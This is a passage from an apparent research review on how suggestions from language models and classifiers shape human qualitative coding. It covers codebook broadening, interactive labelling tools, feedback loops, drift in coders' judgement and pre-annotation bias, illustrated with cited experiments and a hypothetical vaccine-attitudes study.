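A more recent study by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, produced a much larger codebook, with 67 labels. It drew on 45,000 messages between American school staff and an AI platform. Two older Anthropic models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, proposed and applied labels, and the researchers decided which to keep. Three coders with a background in education then used the codebook to label 2,560 new messages, giving each one as many codes as applied.

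These coders added five labels to the existing list: *culturally responsive teaching*, *foreign language skill development*, *classroom management*, *class, school, or community event* and *school district finance*. *Culturally responsive teaching* would otherwise have come under a broader label for adapting lessons to different students. Liu and colleagues see these additions as evidence that people found gaps the models had left, even though the models had processed far more material.

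The models may be only partly responsible for the broader categories. Much of the broadening in this project came from consolidating labels, as it would in most large projects without AI. In an earlier phase, a teacher had asked for culturally relevant activities about fractions for a class of mostly Spanish speakers, and the model labeled the request *creating culturally relevant activities*. That idea probably disappeared when the models and researchers merged thousands of labels into a manageable list. The researchers also removed or combined some rare labels on purpose, such as when they folded *gallery walk*, a classroom exercise, into *collaborative learning*.

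The new messages also came from a later period, so some gaps may reflect changes in how teachers used the platform. The additions show that trained coders can extend a model-assisted list. But no second team built a codebook from the same messages without a model, so it is unclear how many more labels the coders would have created on their own.

Coders in smaller studies also changed the draft. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), three researchers edited or replaced many of an AI's labels. One rejected the label *professional (dis)engagement* because he thought it misrepresented a participant who remained committed to the job. These researchers may have been more critical than a team with a deadline because they were documenting their own judgement of the AI's work.

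*LLMCode* (2025), which reports two studies with 26 designers, found that people both refined a model's output and adapted their own perspectives to its suggestions. A count of edits would measure only the refinements. If a coder's view of the interviews has shifted toward the model's suggestions, the coder will see less need to edit its labels.

Coders who start from a model's draft could miss some of the labels they would have written themselves. *The AI Co-Ethnographer* (2025) compared codebooks written by people with one written by an automated system. The system concentrated on themes, while people occasionally added labels about an individual's life, such as *biographical context*. Each codebook had labels that the others lacked. In the town study, a draft might list every reason for refusing the vaccine but have no label for the resident whose opinion changed after a hospital stay.

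Human involvement may also bring a model's draft closer to what people would write alone. According to *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), Barany and colleagues found in 2024 that a codebook made by people and AI together had a structure similar to one made by people alone, while fully automated codebooks were clear outliers. This is hard to reconcile with a strong, general tendency for coders to settle for whatever the model proposes. But codebooks with similar structures can still differ in a few narrow labels, which are the ones at issue here.

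### What qualitative researchers say about early suggestions

Researchers' objections to early suggestions predate language models. Before building their system, Gao and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, six of whom worried that coders influence each other when they can see each other's labels. Six also wanted AI to suggest labels, preferably based on what they had already written. One doctoral student objected to outside suggestions during the first reading, saying that "any suggestion is biased" and that this is when the thinking happens, but was happy for AI to compare labels afterwards.

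Inexperienced coders had more reason to welcome early help. Several participants in the *CoAIcoder* experiment said that suggestions showed them what a label should look like or helped them get started. Beginners in *CollabCoder* liked having less mental work. Yet four participants in that study said they preferred to read the text before looking at suggestions, so that GPT-3.5 would not shape their first impression. The researchers saw that participants' behaviour did not always match their stated preferences. Some beginners still relied on GPT-3.5 to form their labels, and experts sometimes accepted a suggestion when unsure what a passage meant.

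Some experts value finding the labels themselves. One in the *CollabCoder* study described picking up nuances as "fun" and rated the system poorly on nearly every measure. He worried that researchers might feel obliged to apply labels a model had already chosen. Liu and colleagues cite a related argument by Friedman and colleagues (2024) that AI assistance can weaken a researcher's engagement with the material. A coder who has read 30 interviews closely enough to invent the labels may know things about them that aren't in the codebook.

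Those who favour model assistance mostly answer that the researcher stays in charge. *DeTAILS* (2025) describes a system in which a language model helps at each step and the researcher can edit every label. Eighteen qualitative researchers tried it, and the evaluation found it highly usable. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that people should decide whether to accept what a model proposes. They also point to a real advantage of models, which can consistently process tens of thousands of messages, too many for any team to read in full.

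People who are free to change a list of labels may still not add to it. Overlapping labels are easier to notice than missing ones. The experts who had AI help in Choi and colleagues' study could write new labels freely, but they spent most of their effort grouping and deleting the ones they had received.

The purpose of the coding affects how much this matters. Gao and colleagues distinguish projects that need results quickly from those whose value lies in new interpretations. A health department that wants to count familiar objections to a vaccine may lose little by starting from a sensible draft. A team that wants to discover unfamiliar objections has more to lose, because the draft is most likely to omit those.

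Researchers' preferences may also make their coding less independent. Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, interviewed 16 qualitative researchers with two to seven years of experience. Most preferred to code without AI but were open to suggestions they could accept or reject. Many were less comfortable writing the labels themselves and having AI review them, because this felt like supervision and weakened their sense of owning the work.

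Yet a suggestion at the start can shape a coder's first reading, whereas a review at the end comes too late to affect it. The researchers were uneasy about who has authority over the labels, but a coder can keep that authority even when the model's suggestions determine which labels come to mind. The interviews may also have involved some anchoring. Puranik and colleagues showed participants a prototype with AI-generated themes, and acknowledge that it may have shaped participants' ideas of what AI should do.

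## What happens when the model learns from the coder it advises?

In most experiments so far, the model stayed the same however coders responded to it. Some labelling tools instead retrain the model on the coder's answers during the work, which is called interactive labelling. This should improve the suggestions because the model learns from every correction, but it also learns from every mistaken suggestion the coder accepts, so it may repeat the mistake with more confidence.

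### How interactive labelling works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *ALTO*, built an interactive system for people who have a large collection of documents and no codebook. A topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, first groups the documents into rough themes. The coder and the system then repeat four steps:

1. The coder opens a document and creates a label for it, reuses an existing label or skips the document.
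2. Once the coder has used two different labels, a classifier trains on the labelled documents and updates with every new answer.
3. The system highlights the document that should teach the classifier most, though the coder may open another one.
4. After ten labelled documents, the classifier also proposes labels for other documents, which the coder can approve or change.

Choosing documents for their value to the classifier is active learning. ALTO looks for documents that confuse the classifier, and it measures confusion by entropy:

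entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

In this formula, p is the probability of each label, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose the classifier in the town study gives one excerpt probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for three labels, and another excerpt 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The entropies are 0.57 and 1.56, so the system would send the coder to the second excerpt, which has more even probabilities. ALTO also multiplies entropy by how strongly a document belongs to its theme, which keeps it from picking documents that are merely odd.

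Active learning therefore tends to show coders suggestions for the excerpts the classifier is least sure about. In the example, even the top suggestion has only a 40% chance of being right. Coders probably hesitate over many of the same excerpts, which would make them more open to influence. These labels are also a poor guide to how common each reason is in the town, because the system chose the excerpts for their difficulty.

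Suggestions are least accurate at the start, when the classifier has hardly any examples. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), people judged from census details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The classifier began with two labelled examples and was right 50% to 55% of the time. Some participants saw its prediction with an explanation and had to confirm or reject it. The study concluded that explanations can anchor people who know little about the task to a barely trained model's judgement.

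### Reusing a label is easier than inventing one

Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the TENOR of Labeling*, updated ALTO with newer topic models and called the result TENOR. Its interface showed the three labels the classifier rated most probable for a document, and a dropdown box with a ranked list of all the labels the coder had created so far.

A classifier of this kind can propose only labels that the coder has already created. Suppose the coder in the town study has used *side effects*, *rushed development* and *low personal risk*, which covers people who feel too young and healthy to need the vaccine. The next resident says, "I had it in March, so I'm covered." This answer probably needs a new label, such as *already immune*. But the classifier divides all its probability among the three existing labels, and *low personal risk* gets the largest share. The coder can accept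 that label with a click or stop to think of a new one.

A coder who accepts the suggestion broadens the category *low personal risk* without changing its name. The classifier then learns to apply the label to talk of past infection and suggests it with more confidence for the next such excerpt. The category would broaden even though none of the labels the model suggested was broad.

The choice of documents may have the opposite effect and encourage new labels. The TENOR team expected the most confusing documents to lie on the boundaries between labels, where people are most likely to create new ones. If so, the tool would show coders documents that need a new label but suggest only old ones. It may also miss some of these documents, as Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' classifiers often did.

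TENOR's experiments compared topic models and did not test whether suggestions encourage reuse. Sixty people recruited through Prolific labelled US congressional bills for an hour, in four groups of 15. One group had no topic model, and the others had an older standard model (LDA), a version of LDA that also learned from the user's labels, or a newer model that uses a language model's representation of sentences. The researchers used three measures of how closely the classifier's final grouping of the bills matched the official one. The newer model did best on all three, and every topic model gave better results than having none.

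Six experts then labelled documents about how communities prepare for disasters, three with the older standard model and three with the newer one. After 50 documents, the newer model scored higher on two measures and about the same on the third. In the larger study, all four groups saw the classifier's top three labels, so there was no comparison group to show how many labels people would have invented without those suggestions.

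A quality check on the TENOR labels would not have caught broadening either. Two of the researchers reviewed 800 labelled bills and approved the labels on 787. They approved a label if it matched the official category or a part of it, or if it reflected the content of the bill, which an overly broad label can easily do.

ALTO's experiment has the same gap. Its 40 participants worked for up to 40 minutes in four groups, with or without the overview of themes, and with documents chosen by active learning or at random. All four groups could see the classifier's labels. Both the overview and active learning made the final grouping match the official one more closely. People with the overview created 2.26 labels per theme when active learning chose the documents and 1.96 when they were chosen at random. That fits the idea that confusing documents prompt new labels, but the difference is small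 and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not report a test of it.

In the *CoAIcoder* experiment, which included an unaided group, suggestions based only on a coder's own labels barely changed how many different labels a pair created, so there was little sign that reusing labels kept coders from inventing new ones. But coders had to ask for suggestions, and a tool that always displays the old labels might have more effect.

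A language model can propose labels that the coder has never used. In BASS, a later system by Li and colleagues, a language model offered three candidate labels for each document while a classifier learned from the user's choices. Users approved the suggestions 93% of the time for congressional bills and 62% for invented science-fiction summaries. There was no unaided group, so these rates do not show how often the suggestions changed a decision.

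BASS may have led users to reuse labels too rarely. Users labelled around 50 documents and averaged 46 labels for the bills and 53 for the science fiction, or roughly one label per document. If those averages are typical, most labels grouped very few documents. Generating new suggestions for each document may therefore fragment the list of labels.

### Can a rare label recover?

In the town study's 100 look-alike excerpts, *religious objections* fell from 40% of the labels to 20%, because the screen showed only *side effects* and coders followed half the suggestions they would otherwise have disagreed with. Now suppose that the team retrains the model on the latest labels after each round. The earlier formula then applies again each time:

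new share = 0.5 × coders' own share + 0.5 × suggested share

All four columns below start with that first fall to 20%. What happens next depends on how the tool chooses its suggestions and on whether coders' own judgement changes.

| Round | Top label only, stable judgement | Top label only, drifting judgement | Proportional suggestions, stable judgement | Proportional suggestions, drifting judgement |
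|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.5% | 37.5% | 20% |

With stable judgement, coders would still file 40% of the excerpts under *religious objections* if the suggestions disappeared. With drifting judgement, they come to see the last round's result as normal, so after a round that ended at 20%, they would file only 20% there without suggestions. Proportional suggestions match the share of each category in the past labels, so after a round that ended at 20%, the tool suggests *religious objections* for a random 20% of the excerpts.

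If the screen shows only the top label and coders' own judgement is stable, the rare label's share falls at once from 40% to 20% and stays there. If their judgement drifts all the way to the last result each round, the share halves every round. If it moves only halfway from 40% to the last result, the share settles at about 13%. With proportional suggestions, the share can climb back towards 40%, but only if coders still judge as they did at the start.

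Retraining does not change the results for top-label suggestions. *Side effects* is the most common label at 60% and still the most common at 80%, so a model that was never retrained would make the same suggestions.

Retraining matters more when the early model is wrong about which category is most common. Suppose *religious objections* fits 55% of the excerpts, but a small first batch made *side effects* look more common, so the model suggests *side effects*. Retraining on unaided labels would correct this error. But if coders follow half the suggestions they disagree with, only 27.5% of the new labels are *religious objections*, and retraining seems to confirm the error. Retraining would correct it only if coders followed fewer than about 9% of those suggestions.

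*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses the same problem for models trained on data labelled by earlier models. In one example, photographs show women in health care who could be nurses or doctors, and twice as many are nurses. A model that picks the likelier label calls them all nurses, and those labels then enter the next training set. Calling a random two-thirds of them nurses preserves the original ratio but lowers accuracy, as with the town's look-alike excerpts.

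They also proved a limit on how far such a loop can move a model's labels from those people would give:

maximum shift = (m + k) / m × δ

In each round, people label m new items on their own and the model labels k. One round of training can add at most δ to the skew already in the data. If people and the model label equal numbers and δ is 3 percentage points, the total shift can never exceed 6 points, however many rounds there are. If the model labels nine items for every one that people label, the limit is 30 points.

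This is reassuring only if δ is small and some labels are independent of the model. When a tool shows only the top label for look-alike excerpts, δ is at least 40 points, and the limit is of no use to a team. Labels from coders who see a suggestion on every excerpt are also not clearly independent. If these coders keep their own judgement and follow half the suggestions, about half their labels could count as human. If their judgement drifts completely, m is effectively zero and the formula sets no limit.

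A minority label can survive even when the model always picks the top label. Taori and Hashimoto point out that models that fit their training examples very closely can reproduce the original proportions of labels when they are unsure. For example, a model that copies the label of the most similar earlier excerpt would suggest *religious objections* for about 40% of look-alike excerpts, so coders would keep seeing that label on screen.

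### An experiment with retrained suggestions

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared suggestions from a fixed model with suggestions from a retrained one. (The lead author is not the Beck who worked on *Bias in the Loop*.) In the study, 21 students from one social science course sorted German tweets by what they said about government measures against the pandemic. The labels were *unrelated*, *comment* (for tweets that mentioned a measure without taking sides), *support* and *refute*. The students received written guidelines but no other training.

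Seven students worked unaided. Another seven saw suggestions from a static model, a German version of the language model BERT trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The last seven saw the same model's suggestions in the first round. In the second round, each of them had a personal model, which was retrained on the student's own labels and the expert ones after every ten labels the student made. The interface filled in the suggested label, so students who agreed with it didn't have to do anything, while unaided students had to create every label.

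Each round had 100 tweets, 30 of which were test tweets with expert labels. The researchers removed the data from one student in the retrained group who spent less than a second per tweet and accepted almost every suggestion.

| | Unaided | Static suggestions | Retrained suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test tweets, round 1 | 74% | 90% | 84% |
| Accuracy on test tweets, round 2 | 68% | 92% | 82% |
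| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa), round 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa), round 2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Suggestions accepted, round 1 | – | 73% | 68% |
| Suggestions accepted, round 2 | – | 72% | 69% |

Students with suggestions were more accurate and agreed with each other more than students without them. Retraining the model brought no clear further gain. In the first round, when the static and retrained groups both had the same model, their accuracy already differed by six points, which shows how much groups of seven can differ by chance.

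#### Why the gain in accuracy is hard to interpret

The researchers drew the test tweets from the 200 expert-labelled tweets they had used to build the model. The model's suggestions were right for 97% of test tweets in the static group and 94% in the retrained group. The model was right for only 68% of expert-labelled tweets held back from training.

A student who accepted every suggestion would therefore have scored 97% in the static group. The actual students scored 91% over the two rounds, so their changes introduced more errors than they fixed on these tweets. The test mostly measured how willing they were to accept unusually good suggestions.

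The benefit on new tweets may have been much smaller. Unaided students scored 71% over both rounds, so static suggestions closed 20 of the 26 points between their accuracy and the model's. If students had followed suggestions as readily on new tweets, where the model was right perhaps 68% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 69%, slightly lower than that of unaided students.

They were probably more selective than that. Given their accuracy on the test tweets, the static group must have accepted about 90% of the suggestions there. If the overall acceptance rate of roughly 72% covers both kinds of tweet, they accepted only about 65% on the new ones. But the new tweets had no expert labels, so nobody can check whether the students rejected the right suggestions.

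#### Did the students learn or copy?

The shares of each label on the new tweets also changed:

| Label | Unaided | Static suggestions | Retrained suggestions | Experts, on their 200 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 40.1% | 32.7% | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| Comment | 34.6% | 41.5% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Support | 13.3% | 15.5% | 17.3% | 21.5% |
| Refute | 12.0% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 7.5% |

*Comment* was the largest class in the expert data, and the model suggested it too often, as one would expect from the class imbalance. Students in the static group changed 99 *comment* suggestions to *unrelated*. For example, one tweet reported that Naomi Campbell had worn a protective suit on a trip. It mentioned protective "measures", but they had nothing to do with the government. Students changed another 88 *comment* suggestions to *support* or *refute*, often because a tweet implied an opinion without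 stating it.

Despite these corrections, students with static suggestions used *comment* more than unaided students did. They may have absorbed part of the model's error. But the experts used *comment* even more often, so the suggestions may instead have taught students to read the tweets as experts do. Both groups with suggestions were closer than the unaided group to the experts' shares of all four labels.

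The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the model had learned from the experts' labels, so students who agreed more with the model usually agreed more with the experts too. Expert labels for the new tweets would have shown whether the extra uses of *comment* were correct. A third round without suggestions would have shown whether students had learned anything lasting.

The researchers also trained new models on each group's labels and tested them on the expert-labelled tweets. Models trained on labels from students who saw suggestions did better than models trained on labels from unaided students. Beck and colleagues conclude that the suggestions passed on the experts' knowledge. But students copying the suggestions could produce the same result, since their labels would then contain the predictions of a model trained on those same tweets.

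The shift to *comment* is only ambiguous evidence for a pull towards common labels. *Comment* was the most common label among the experts, but *unrelated* was the most common among unaided students. The assisted groups used *unrelated* less than the unaided students did and used *support* more, although *support* was fairly rare. Movement towards the model describes these results better than a pull towards common labels.

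#### Did retraining amplify the bias?

The students' average acceptance of the model's suggestions hardly changed between the two rounds in either group, so Beck and colleagues found no general amplification. If students had gradually trusted the model more, or taken on its habits, they would probably have accepted more suggestions in the second round. In the calculation for the town study, acceptance stays at 80% when judgement is stable and rises to 90% and then 95% when it drifts. The students' results look more like stable judgement, though two rounds is a short time for drift to show.

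The average hides differences between students. After 40 labels, every personal model disagreed with the static one on at least ten tweets, and models diverged more for students who made more corrections. One student accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, while another, whose model had changed less, accepted the most. A feedback loop would produce roughly this pattern, because a student who accepts every suggestion trains the model on its own predictions, which should change it little.

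Two features of the design may have kept amplification low. The personal models trained on at most 70 labels from the student alongside 200 from experts, so independent labels always made up at least 74% of the training data. The researchers also removed the data of the student most likely to reinforce the model's errors. Removing careless work was reasonable, but a real project might not notice such work.

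### Does the coder's own judgement drift?

Whether a rare label just becomes less common or keeps becoming less common depends on whether people's own judgement changes. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured such a change directly in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. People saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

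The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. The network amplified the skew because the human labels were noisy. A network trained on accurate labels with a 3-point skew reproduced that skew, while one trained on random labels with the same skew answered "more sad" every time. This is an extreme form of the problem with the look-alike excerpts. Inconsistent coders could therefore produce a more skewed model than consistent coders with the same average bias.

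Another 50 people then worked with the network that had learned from the first group. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When they disagreed with the network, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also changed, even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that face. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network and 61.4% of the time by the last of six blocks, which moved them about three-quarters of the way to the network's rate.

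People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift. Both the answers and beliefs about their source seem to have mattered. In the last block, the rate of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% among participants who believed that the network was a person, and 54.6% among those who believed that human answers came from AI. Langeborg and Eriksson found that the stated source of an anchor made no difference. The results may differ because repeated exposure gives people more chances to learn from a source they respect.

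Another experiment used a task closer to choosing among several labels. Participants picked which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, and 38.2% of the time afterward. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Seeing skewed examples can thus change how people apply a category, even when no one suggests an answer for the case they are judging.

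It is unclear how much of this carries over to coding, because a coder can reread an excerpt and consult a definition, while a glance at 12 faces leaves little to reason about. The researchers also did not retrain the network on the new participants' answers, so they tested only one round of the feedback loop. They did not establish how long the drift lasts after the AI is removed.

People may not notice the drift in themselves. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what share of moving dots was heading right while working with accurate, biased or noisy algorithms. The accurate algorithm made participants' own estimates more accurate and the biased one made them more biased, by about the same amount relative to how much people varied. Yet participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. A coder's assurance that the suggestions have not affected their judgement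 is therefore weak evidence.

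## When do suggestions improve coding?

People who code without suggestions are not very consistent, even with themselves. Lyberg reports cases in which a coder given the same material twice coded more than 10% of it differently the second time. A model that always proposes the same label for the same wording could catch many of these slips. Suggestions can also show beginners how to apply the codebook and, when the list of codes is too long to read, narrow it to a few candidates. The German students who saw suggestions matched the experts' labels more often than unaided students did, though the test tweets came from the model's training data.

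Suggestions improve coding when the model has learned a sound standard. Coders who move towards its labels then also move towards the right answers, so their higher agreement reflects greater accuracy.

### Choosing from a long list

Desmond and colleagues tested their five-label shortlist on 54 experienced workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk. Each worker practised on 21 customer inquiries to a phone company, with feedback, and then labelled 79 others. For example, the correct label for "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?" was *network complaints*. Specialists in customer service chatbots had set the correct labels, and workers earned a bonus of 2 cents for each one they matched.

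Nineteen workers saw all 21 labels in alphabetical order. The others saw a shortlist from one of two models and could expand it to the full list.

| | Unaided | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first suggestion correct | – | 44% | 59% |
| Correct label among the five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Workers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Average seconds per inquiry | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

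Workers who saw the weaker model's suggestions were more accurate than both unaided workers and the model's own first guess. The gain with the stronger model was less certain (p < 0.07) than the gain with the weaker one (p < 0.03). Accuracy also varied half as much between workers when they had suggestions, so the least accurate workers may have gained the most.

The five-label shortlist helped most when workers found a label on it. With the weaker model, they were right 83% of the time when they chose from the shortlist and 66% when they opened the full list. With the stronger model, they were right 81% and 60% of the time. Workers took about 7 seconds to choose from the shortlist with either model. When they opened the full list, they took 15 seconds with the weaker model and 18 with the stronger one, partly because the list was sorted by probability and its order changed with every inquiry.

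However, opening the full list is only a rough sign that the correct label was missing from the shortlist of five. Workers with the weaker model opened the full list for 29% of inquiries, although the correct label was missing for only 14%. The correct label was therefore already on the screen at least half the times they opened it. Workers probably opened the list when they were unsure, which would lower their accuracy on those inquiries whatever the shortlist contained. To measure the harm from a missing label, the researchers would have to compare aided and unaided workers on the inquiries where it was missing.

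The stronger model did not make workers more accurate, even though its first suggestion was right more often. Workers accepted about 90% of correct first suggestions from either model, but they also accepted 26% of the stronger model's wrong ones and only 11% of the weaker model's. They therefore adopted the model's mistake on about 11% of all inquiries with the stronger model and 6% with the weaker one.

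Desmond and colleagues suspect that the weaker model's high-confidence mistakes made workers more cautious. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, in *Pre-annotation Matters*, similarly found that people correcting grammatical labels for an Alsatian dialect adjusted their effort to how good the labels seemed. But the stronger model's remaining mistakes may also have been on inquiries that confuse people, and unaided workers might have made some of the same ones.

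Suggestions can save more time when the list of categories is too long to read. For *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recruited 18 advanced medical students and recent graduates to mark the medical terms in hospital notes and link each one to a concept in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. The abbreviation "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a heart valve disease. Showing ten suggested concepts per term cut the median time to choose from 6 seconds to 3 without lowering accuracy.

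These clinicians usually noticed when the suggestions were inadequate. They searched the vocabulary for 17% of terms when the correct concept was among the ten suggestions, and for more than 80% when the software had failed to find it. For one group, the researchers also deleted some of the correct concepts that the software had found. This group searched for only 73% of the affected terms, perhaps because they expected the software to handle them. They labelled 53% of these terms correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups.

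One of their mistakes was to accept *ultrasonography* for "echo" instead of searching for *echocardiogram*. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, so the label was true but too broad. This is only one example, but it shows how people who know the difference can settle for a broad label when the narrow one is missing from the shortlist.

### Could studies that found no bias have detected one?

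Some studies report that pre-annotating text saves time without lowering quality. In *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* (2012), Lingren, Deleger and colleagues used dictionaries to mark diagnoses and symptoms before people checked them. This saved 3% to 29% of the time per item. Neither inter-coder agreement nor the coders' performance fell, and the team concluded that the method introduced no bias. The same researchers examined speed and bias again in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias* (2014), using 1,400 trial announcements.

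Steady agreement between coders is weak evidence against bias, because coders who copy the same mistake agree more. Performance scores are better evidence, but only if the people who made the reference labels had not seen the dictionaries' suggestions. Levy and colleagues add that earlier studies of pre-annotation usually had two to four coders and mostly compared overall scores, without directly examining when coders accepted wrong suggestions.

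*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) reports a small experiment that found bias. Two people labelled the words in 50 English sentences by part of speech, choosing from 36 labels such as adjective and past participle. Later they corrected labels that two models had given the same sentences. A good model (96% accurate) had labelled half of the sentences, and a poor one (82% accurate) had labelled the other half.

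| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when correcting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Better coder, good model | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Better coder, poor model | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker coder, good model | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker coder, poor model | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Averaged over all four rows, accuracy rises slightly, from 96.3% to 96.6%, but the weaker coder clearly improves while the better one gets worse. The better coder's new errors with the poor model were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. However, each row covers only about 500 words, so the loss amounts to about 12 words.

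With the good model, chance-corrected agreement between the two coders rose from 0.95 to 0.98. But both coders labelled four past participles as adjectives, one of the model's recurring mistakes. The better coder had hardly ever done this when working alone. Pre-annotation had replaced some of that coder's random errors with systematic ones, and the shared errors would appear as an improvement in an agreement score.

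*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) used a design that could detect bias. Nine experts in medicine or teaching read texts in which students explained how they had diagnosed a fictional patient or a pupil's difficulties. The experts marked where the students proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, evaluated it or drew a conclusion. Five experts received suggestions, and the other four coded the same texts without ever seeing any.

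Before the suggestions began, the aided and unaided experts agreed with the model about equally. With suggestions, the aided experts' agreement with the model was 0.07 to 0.14 higher on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. In later rounds without suggestions, this gap almost disappeared in teaching, but part of it remained in medicine, which could be a sign of learning or drift.

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge this bias but call it negligible, mainly because an aided expert and an unaided one agreed with each other about as well as two unaided experts did. The shift was therefore within the range of ordinary disagreement. However, combining several people's labels can cancel out ordinary disagreements but not a shared shift towards a model. If most of the coders have seen the same suggestion, a majority vote can preserve its errors.

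The small effect in Schulz's study may still be evidence that some experts resist suggestions. Choi and colleagues' policy experts moved much further towards GPT-4's suggestions, although the two studies measured agreement differently. Schulz's experts had already coded about 250 texts each, and the models making the suggestions were mediocre, with F1 scores of about 0.6. The suggestions also stayed grey until an expert clicked to accept them, so ignoring a suggestion did not count as agreeing with it.

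The differences in label use between aided and unaided experts are tiny, but they fit a pull towards the model better than a pull towards common labels. Aided medical experts used *evidence evaluation* slightly more than unaided ones, as the model did. Aided teaching experts used it slightly less and *hypothesis generation* more, again like the model, even though *evidence evaluation* was the most common label.

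### Correcting the model but adding less

When a model fills in only some of the labels, coders have to correct its mistakes and find what it missed. Levy and colleagues tested both tasks in a second stage with the same clinicians. In advance, the software marked the medical terms whose wording exactly matched the vocabulary, about three-quarters of the total. It gave 85% of the marked terms the right concept. Three clinicians worked without this help.

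The clinicians corrected most of the wrong concepts, and the median clinician accepted 17% of them. Many of the mistakes they accepted sounded right. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten clinicians accepted *persistence*, which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. One group also received markings on words that should have had no label, such as "sister", and kept a third of them.

Clinicians with suggestions were worse at finding terms the software had missed. The median clinician in this group marked 58% of them, compared with 74% for those working without suggestions. Only three clinicians worked without suggestions, but comparing each group with its own earlier work shows the same pattern. On terms of this kind, the group with suggestions found 12 percentage points fewer than in the first stage, while the group without found 4 points more.

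The clinicians did not notice the change. All of them said the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to mark. One wrote about double-checking for parts without labels, although the share of those terms that this person marked had fallen from 63% to 37%.

Suggestions still raised the total number of terms found, because people working alone also miss easy ones. Clinicians without suggestions marked 89% of the terms that the software would have labelled correctly, and those with suggestions accepted over 99% of them. If these medians hold for the whole set, the totals are roughly:

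- **With suggestions:** 0.76 × 99% + 0.24 × 58% = 89%
- **Without suggestions:** 0.76 × 89% + 0.24 × 74% = 85%

With suggestions, the clinicians did better on ordinary terms but worse on unusual ones. The drop was largest for compound terms, where the median share fell from 64% without suggestions to 31% with them. Everyone without suggestions marked "decompensated CHF" (heart failure that has become worse), but only half of those with suggestions did. The software had probably marked "CHF" already, because that abbreviation is a standard term. If so, a clinician who moved on left the broader label, *heart failure*, in place without having chosen it over the narrower one.

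The same could happen in the town study. Suppose the model has already labelled "My cousin's heart went funny after hers, and I've got a bad heart" as *side effects*. That label is correct, so the coder has nothing to fix and may not add *existing illness*.

Neither competence nor expertise reliably kept the clinicians from accepting wrong suggestions or adding fewer labels. Their accuracy in the first stage did not predict who would do either. The clinician who accepted the largest share of wrong concepts, 58%, had been more accurate than average for their group.

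### When the broad label is the right one

A broad label is sometimes the most accurate one. If a resident says only "I don't trust what's in it", the coder can't tell whether the worry is about *side effects* or *unknown ingredients*, so *safety worries* is the narrowest label the excerpt supports. A coder who would have guessed *side effects* but chooses *safety worries* after seeing it suggested has picked a broader, more accurate label.

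Swedish census coders often made the opposite mistake. In the 1970 census, Lyberg reports, many people described their jobs too vaguely for the detailed list of occupations. Every major group of occupations and industries had a code for "non-specified" cases, but administrators worried about having too many of them, so coders sometimes had to guess at a specific code instead. Lyberg argues that they could have avoided many errors by using the non-specified codes more often.

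For the 1975 census, Statistics Sweden encouraged wider use of these codes and merged some occupations that people's answers didn't distinguish, such as chemists with physicists and tailors with dressmakers. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% to almost 8%. Merging categories automatically lowers the error rate, because coders can no longer confuse the merged occupations. The census also had fewer variables that year, and errors fell for all of them, so the broader codes can explain only part of the improvement.

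Lyberg did not want coders to use the general code whenever they had any doubt, because the resulting tables would have little value, much as if people had not answered the question. Statistics Sweden instead collected complete information on a sample of the vague cases and used it to estimate totals for the narrower groups. The general code helped by recording which answers needed more information, which a confident guess would have hidden.

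Survey researchers still use general codes for unclear or unusual answers. In *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026), young Americans explained why they would or would not date someone from the other political party. The codebook had separate codes for people who refused because of different values and people who expected conflict, and another for refusals with an unclear or unusual reason. The answer "Not my kink!" received this last code. For that answer, suggesting the general code would have been better than suggesting any specific one.

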